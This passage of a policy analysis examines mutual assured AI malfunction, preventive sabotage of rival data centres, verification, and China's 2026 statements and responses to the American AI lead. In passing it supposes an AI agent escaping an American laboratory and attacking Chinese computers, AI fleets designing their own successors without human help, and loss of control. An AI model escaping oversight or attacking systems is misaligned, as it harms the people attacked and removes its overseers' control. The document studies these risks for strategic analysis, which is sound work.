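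Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are more doubtful about preventive war in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They note that states have historically fought to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but they give several reasons why this case could differ. Officials have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

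Their own counterexample is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China and the United States might fight over anyway. Delaney agrees that attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once a war over Taiwan had begun.

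Their doubt about science fiction has probably lost the most force. Both governments discussed advanced AI at summit level in 2026, and American officials describe the technology as a contest the country must not lose. The nuclear doubt remains strong. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but Iran has no nuclear weapons and was already in conflict with the United States.

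A rival could also respond to a sprint by speeding up its own programme. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a Chinese crash programme to build AGI, many participants favoured helping American companies through more investment and looser energy rules, and some looked for ways to give laboratories access to secret government data. For a country only slightly behind, racing harder is easier and safer than an attack, but a country with few chips is less likely to succeed that way.

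### At what point would a rival act?

An AI project becomes dangerous gradually, unlike a nuclear launch, which is a distinct event. Delaney warns that the United States could add chips and lengthen its training runs a little at a time, so that China would never see a clear moment to intervene. Critics of MAIM conclude that it can't deter anyone, because no government would know which step was forbidden.

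Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their theory does have a red line, because they would treat a huge fleet of AIs designing its own successors without human help as clear grounds for disruption. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no enemy has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Similarly, Delaney points out that nobody knows precisely what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet the uncertainty makes Russia more careful.

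These examples are less reassuring than they seem because flying a warplane over a border and attacking a power grid are hostile acts that few people could mistake for normal business. AI companies train better models all the time, and AI already does a growing share of the research. Companies would either ignore a vague threat against going "too far" or take it to forbid much of what the industry does.

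Hendrycks and Khoja propose that governments reduce the uncertainty by discussing red lines and starting with small acts of sabotage that show displeasure. Delaney also expects gradual escalation, which would leave time for a settlement. That might work between governments that talk regularly, but in a crisis the victim could see a small attack as the start of a large one.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that full recursive self-improvement might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. Evidence from 2026 mildly favours them, because progress at Anthropic has only about doubled in pace and people still direct the work. A slower takeoff gives a rival time to notice, but it also makes a decisive advantage less likely. Sabotage therefore makes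 most sense when progress is fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough to interrupt.

### What can rivals see?

Satellite photos of a data centre can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers, training a new model or running thousands of automated researchers. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR needed 11 weeks inside the company to tentatively estimate how much AI was speeding up its work. A foreign intelligence service might steal better information than METR received, but it would have the same trouble interpreting it.

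Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore both believe they would win a confrontation, and one might not know that the other had broken into its systems. Hidden capabilities could also lead a rival to attack a project that posed no immediate threat.

The American habit of calling all AI "super intelligence" makes such a mistake easier, and so does official boasting about programmes such as the Genesis Mission. Both may raise a rival's estimate of s, the chance that a sprint would succeed, even if there is no sprint.

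Hiding the project would not remove the danger. A secret sprint might finish before anyone interfered, but a rival that discovered it halfway through would see the secrecy as proof of hostile intent. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an opaque and heavily protected race to cause panic.

Good security creates a similar problem. Delaney says that people who want MAIM to work should not push AI companies to the highest level of protection, because rivals need to be able to see into one another's projects and disrupt them by cyberattack. Otherwise they might turn to missiles. This advice conflicts with almost every other aim in AI security. If Chinese intelligence can get into a laboratory, criminals might also be able to steal a model from it. Supporters of a sprint would reject the advice outright, and so would most people who want to use the lead for caution, since their lead disappears if China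 can steal the results.

### Would dispersing the data centres help?

A sprint concentrates chips in one project, which gives an attacker a clear target. Today an attacker would have to disable sites belonging to many companies, most of which also serve ordinary customers. Katzke and Futerman note that the extreme security a national project needs would probably require gathering everything in a few places, making the project more vulnerable to a single attack.

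The United States could instead train models across many sites or move the work into protected underground facilities. Delaney thinks this might let American development continue through an attack. But it would take a lot of time and money, and the delay could allow China to catch up. A rival might also tamper with a model during training, or merely claim to have done so, leaving American commanders unsure whether to trust their own AI.

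Protection may even bring forward the attack it is meant to prevent. If China could see that American data centres would be much harder to damage in two years, it would have a reason to act before q, the chance that sabotage works, fell. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

### Would the victim give in?

MAIM can keep the peace only if the United States would respond to sabotage by stopping. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND doubt that it would. They argue, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a state that halts its programme out of fear loses roughly the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged. If so, the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason not to try.

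That is a powerful objection, but the two losses are not quite equal. A state that races and is attacked has also spent the money, lost the hardware and perhaps started a war, whereas one that stops can keep its data centres and sell ordinary AI services. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat is useful even against a determined racer, because the racer has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research, and may choose less alarming methods. If the racer ignores every warning, other states at least learn what it intends.

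The RAND critics also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe the bid for dominance, and that sabotage in response would be self-defence. Even if they are right about the ethics, Americans who lost power or hospital computers in an attack on a nearby data centre would probably not see it as self-defence. Delaney observes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces that an attack might look more aggressive than the attacker intended.

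Hendrycks and Khoja cite the generals' warning about cyberattacks to show that vague red lines can deter, but the same warning might also cover the sabotage that MAIM relies on. If attacks on important American computers can bring a nuclear response, China has to weigh that risk before it sabotages a data centre. Washington's other promises also become less believable if it has promised to respond and then does nothing.

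Delaney still thinks that the United States would probably back down. Most voters don't care about world dominance and would care very much about a nuclear war. American leaders could also save face by saying that they had slowed down because of their own safety concerns. But hawks might call any concession weakness, and Washington could take Beijing's threats for a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. A settlement would be easier if China slowed its own AI programme too, because the United States would have little reason to accept one if China sabotaged American projects while building up its own.

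### Making sabotage less tempting

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics of MAIM often blame the proposal for risks that any race to superintelligence would create. That is fair for poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs, which would be dangerous even if no one had proposed MAIM. But advising governments to prepare for sabotage and threaten it openly could add to those risks, for example by making the other side more suspicious.

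Better verification would help both supporters and critics of MAIM. If inspectors could confirm that large data centres were not running automated AI research, a rival would have less reason to fear a hidden sprint. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would push states to accept such inspections. Katzke and Futerman also want verification, but as part of an agreement not to build superintelligence. Delaney recommends research on verification whatever one thinks of MAIM.

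Another approach is to reduce L, what a rival stands to lose. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends giving priority to resilience and to countering the new weapons that AI might give an adversary, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to prevent it by force. This approach would reassure China more if China could also protect itself, which American strategists might not welcome.

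Shared dangers could also make agreement easier. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to game-theory models of the race. Root finds that these risks, which grow as development continues, could create conditions for cooperation. This fits Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, in which a state wants to race less as the dangers of racing become clearer.

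### What if China were ahead?

American strategists have begun to consider sabotage themselves in case China takes the lead. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who was a national security official in the Obama administration. The report assumes that AGI is close or already exists and examines how it would affect the rivalry between the two countries. It recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might act to keep China from building AGI. It also advises Washington to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

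Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's reasoning that a "laggard state" might try to sabotage the leader's systems by cyberattack or by getting people inside. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also discusses military strikes on data centres, which he recognises could lead to a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, called the idea of such strikes reckless.

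Stokes wants Washington to study how it could intervene, but does not predict that China will win. Holding an exercise is also very different from deciding to attack. Stokes writes that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength, and might fail. A government may thus consider sabotage without being sure that a rival's success would be decisive, which makes the danger broader than Katzke and Futerman's assumptions suggest.

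Stokes imagines an America that has fallen behind, whereas Chinese planners already face a rival with several times their compute. If a former White House official thinks the United States should prepare for that situation, someone in Beijing is probably doing the same. The report also showed how quickly the subject leads to talk of retaliation. According to yam News, a Taiwanese news site, Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat an American strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and hit back at targets in the United States.

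## How does China read the American lead, and what has it done?

Chinese officials object to the American lead in AI mainly because Washington uses it to hold back China's technology. In statements from July to October 2026, they threatened to retaliate for sanctions on Chinese companies but did not threaten to stop an American superintelligence project. China's published strategy is to spread AI through its economy, and most of its documented responses to the lead help it catch up. None of this rules out secret plans for preventive sabotage, which a government would be unlikely to announce.

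### What officials have said

The commerce ministry used some of the harshest language on 9 September 2026, when it answered American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson saw the accusations as further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power. The spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models, and said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

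Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* also calls for a crackdown on distillation, but it was published three days later, so the ministry was not replying to it. China officially replied on 14 September, when a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, about the essay. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest.

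The fullest official account of the danger is an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service. He published it on 13 September in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. JRJ (2026), a Chinese finance portal, summarises the six AI risks he identifies. One directly concerns the American lead. Chen writes that certain countries use their advantages in theory, model design and computing power to keep advanced technology from others in the name of national security. Their methods include company blacklists, technology controls, control over industry standards and closed models.

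Two of the other risks are closer to the fears behind preventive sabotage. Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that hacking has entered a new phase, in which AI finds software flaws in bulk and links them into attacks. He considers this a serious danger to China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen also expects the side with better algorithms to hold the initiative in battle, citing the use of AI to identify targets in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran.

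The six risks are serious military worries about tools that already exist. They do not include the possibility that the United States reaches superintelligence first and dictates terms to China.

Xi Jinping has spoken in more general terms. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, he compared AI to a legendary horse that could run 500 kilometres in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's commentary on the speech (2026) reports that he wanted AI to remain under human control at all times. He also urged countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security and putting one's own security above that of others. He named no country, but Chinese officials often make the same complaint about American chip controls.

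Official texts like these are good evidence of what the leadership wants its citizens and foreign governments to hear, but poor evidence of what its intelligence services believe. China would call the chip controls unfair if it wanted them lifted, whether or not it feared superintelligence.

### What Chinese commentators have said

The *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, counted 12 mentions of China in Amodei's essay and asked three researchers to respond. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reports their arguments:

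- Xiang Ligang, a commentator on technology policy, thinks Amodei contradicts himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down.
- Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, thinks AI companies gain by making their technology seem mysterious and dangerous. Politicians then treat them as "strategic infrastructure", which raises their value and makes it harder for competitors to enter the market.
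- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese models that anyone can download.

Xiang has found a weakness in Amodei's plan. The other two arguments are about Amodei's motives, and they do little to answer his warning, because they could be right even if AI has begun to speed up its own development. Liu did add that people should take the long-term risks seriously. The newspaper chose these three researchers, so their views are better evidence of the official line than of the range of opinion among Chinese experts.

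Chinese media reacted more angrily to the Center for a New American Security's discussion of strikes on Chinese data centres. Guancha (2026), a Shanghai news site, took its headline from the American analyst who had called the idea reckless. It objected that the report turned a technology nobody had yet built into a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. It noted that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but said that discussing such strikes openly would damage relations.

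Even Hu Xijin, the former *Global Times* editor, proposed only retaliation for an American attack. Neither he nor Guancha claimed that China had a right to strike first to stop an American breakthrough. Guancha's objection would apply equally to a Chinese attack on an American data centre. Governments sometimes condemn what they plan to do themselves, so these statements are only mild evidence of Chinese restraint.

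Xie Siqiang (2026), a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, the Chinese armed forces' main research institute, took a calmer view in the military's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*. He warned that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgments and that autonomous systems could escalate a conflict if people lost control of them. He recommended more dialogue and more rules, but did not discuss the American lead. The newspaper published the article for the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing that foreign officials attend, so he had reason to sound conciliatory.

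### A strategy of using AI widely

China's plans and spending are better evidence than its rhetoric, because they are harder to fake. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told a U.S. House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). He said they see AI as a general-purpose technology that can improve many industries and services. He acknowledged that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and a race to AGI mattered, but in his view China is running other races, in efficiency, adoption and robotics.

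The main national programme, AI Plus, covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation, according to Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. These include factory software, care for the elderly and city management. By Chen's figures, more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, and Chinese models were handling over 140 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. That is about 280,000 tokens a day for each user, far more than most people could read, so much of the demand probably comes from companies' software.

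A shortage of chips has also led Chinese developers to make models that need less computing power to run. Many of these models use only a small part of their network for each token. Developers also store the weights with fewer digits, which saves memory and computing power but can make a model less accurate. American companies use the same techniques, but Chan thinks the techniques matter more to Chinese companies, which have fewer chips.

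Chinese companies give away many of their models. Chan reports that downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face have overtaken downloads of American ones, and that Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen to answer its customers. American companies, which mostly keep their best models closed, still earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do. But widely used free models could give China influence over technical standards abroad even if its best model is a few months behind.

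Robotics suits China's existing strengths in batteries, sensors and electric cars. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Robotics is also a priority in the latest Five-Year Plan and for a new state venture fund of $138 billion. Chan adds that American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, but may struggle to match China's scale of manufacturing.

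The first of two reasons to be careful with this evidence is that China may have chosen these goals partly because it can't yet compete in a race to AGI. Alibaba's planned spending on AI comes to about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion between them in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. A government whose companies are so far behind has little reason to announce a race to AGI, however valuable it thinks AGI would be. Chan himself attributes China's priorities partly to its lack of chips and capital. If he is right, those priorities could change as more Chinese chips become available.

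The second is that some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about building AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. In the United States, too, companies rather than the government are trying to build such systems. A Chinese company could therefore make considerable progress while official policy still focused on using AI in factories and hospitals, though it would need far more compute than any Chinese company now has.

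### Did official views change in 2026?

Chan testified in April, the month Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos and before progress sped up in the summer. By September, Chinese officials were treating advanced AI as a more serious security problem. Chen called advanced AI a new arena of strategic rivalry among major powers. The day after his article appeared, the Cyberspace Administration published a new version of its AI governance framework, which Martin says deals mainly with robots and autonomous agents. The framework lists "loss of control" among the core risks, but it is non-binding guidance.

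The strategy seems to have changed much less. In Cowhig's translation, Chen still calls for self-reliance and an "application-oriented approach", with security as the baseline. He also wants to mobilise the whole country's resources for a leap in its AI capabilities. That could include a crash programme to build superintelligence, but he mentions the leap alongside better education and health care. Chinese officials seem to have become more worried about what American AI can do, but they don't seem to have decided to race for superintelligence themselves.

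### Catching up

China's largest response to the lead has been to build its own chips. Chan calls this effort "Manhattan Project-like", a description that fits chips much better than any Chinese work on superintelligence. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market. In 2025, Chinese chips made up 41 percent of that market, and Huawei sold about half of those. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chip in 2026, and Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 of its own.

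The main obstacle is manufacturing. SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers want to raise their annual output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers (silicon discs that factories cut into chips) to 100,000 within one or two years. Chan thinks China's prototype extreme ultraviolet machine is probably years from commercial use. The programme makes China less vulnerable to American pressure, and it would be the first step if China later decided to sprint.

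Chinese companies have also obtained American technology by smuggling chips, renting compute abroad and distilling models. Chan thinks these methods explain only part of their success. Distillation can improve a model only so far, and American researchers recognise that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations. Up to half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022.

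### Trade retaliation

China has answered American chip controls with trade measures before. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened the controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in electronics and weapons. Beijing suspended the ban during a trade truce in November 2025.

In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies for alleged theft of trade secrets and ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry, which had earlier promised "resolute countermeasures", demanded on 21 October that the United States reverse both steps and said that China would take "all necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry announced no specific countermeasure, and it asked Washington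 to make good use of the two countries' new talks on AI.

### Talks with Washington and with everyone else

The two governments agreed on those talks at the Washington summit in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' announcements, which match almost word for word except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". The announcements also cover a communication channel for AI incidents. The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

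If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, the United States could use an incident channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack, and China might believe the explanation. The channel would do much less to calm fears of a sprint, because the announcements neither provide for inspections nor limit what either country may build.

Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that the September summit between Trump and Xi produced few breakthroughs. The two leaders planned to meet twice more in 2026, first at the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen and then at an international summit in the United States. Regular meetings let China raise its fears before it acts on them, but Trump refused any deeper cooperation on AI as soon as the September summit was over.

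China has also been looking for partners elsewhere. The World AI Cooperation Organization was founded in Shanghai just before Xi's speech in July. According to Xinhua's report on the speech (2026), his offers to developing countries included 5,000 training places over five years and AI centres for regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League. This is China's answer to the US programme to export American AI to its allies. If many countries come to depend on Chinese models, an American lead will give the United States less influence over them.

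### Is there evidence of sabotage?

These documented responses help China build, buy or copy what it lacks. None is sabotage meant to stop an American sprint. Chan spoke at a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", where a known attack on an American AI project would have been very relevant. He said Chinese laboratories had kept up through efficiency, smuggling, overseas compute and distillation.

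Preparations for sabotage could easily stay hidden. A spy who can copy a model's weights may also be able to damage them, and an outsider might not be able to tell which a break-in was meant to do. A company might also mistake a well-disguised attack for an ordinary fault, or keep quiet about it to protect its share price.

China probably has much of the skill it would need to attack an American AI project. Martin describes leaked documents that appear to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Anthropic reported in September that a Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members seemed to be undergraduates, had used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Beijing routinely denies carrying out cyberattacks. Neither case involves an attack on an American AI project, but they suggest that if China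 has held back, a lack of skill is probably not the main reason.

### Why might China be holding back?

Chinese leaders may doubt that superintelligence is coming soon or that it would be decisive. If so, they would see the American lead as a commercial and military disadvantage that they could reduce over time, and would have little reason to risk a war over it. China's spending on applications fits this explanation, and so do the commentators who treat American warnings as marketing.

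Doubts like these could disappear quickly. Within five months of Mythos's limited release, China's top intelligence official had named it as a sign of danger to the country's infrastructure. A convincing demonstration that AI can do research without people might change official views about superintelligence just as fast. American companies would probably publicise such a result themselves.

The other possibility is that Chinese leaders already take superintelligence seriously but think an attack would do China too much harm. It could lead to war with a nuclear power, and it would damage chips and models that Chinese companies use. They may also expect to copy any American breakthrough within months, in which case they would lose less by waiting.

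If this explanation is right, China's restraint depends on conditions that American policy is changing. If the November 2026 rule on remote access and the crackdown on distillation succeed, China will have less to lose from damaging American data centres and less hope of keeping up by copying. The risk of nuclear war, probably the strongest deterrent, would remain.

The public evidence fits scepticism a little better than deterrence as an explanation for China's calm, because China's plans and spending both focus on using AI widely rather than on reaching advanced AI first. But a government that was deterred might well spend in the same way. The difference matters most for how much warning the United States would get. If China's leaders are sceptical, a change of mind would probably show in their speeches and in how Chinese companies use their chips. If they are already afraid and have only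 been deterred from acting, they could decide to act without any visible change in what they say.
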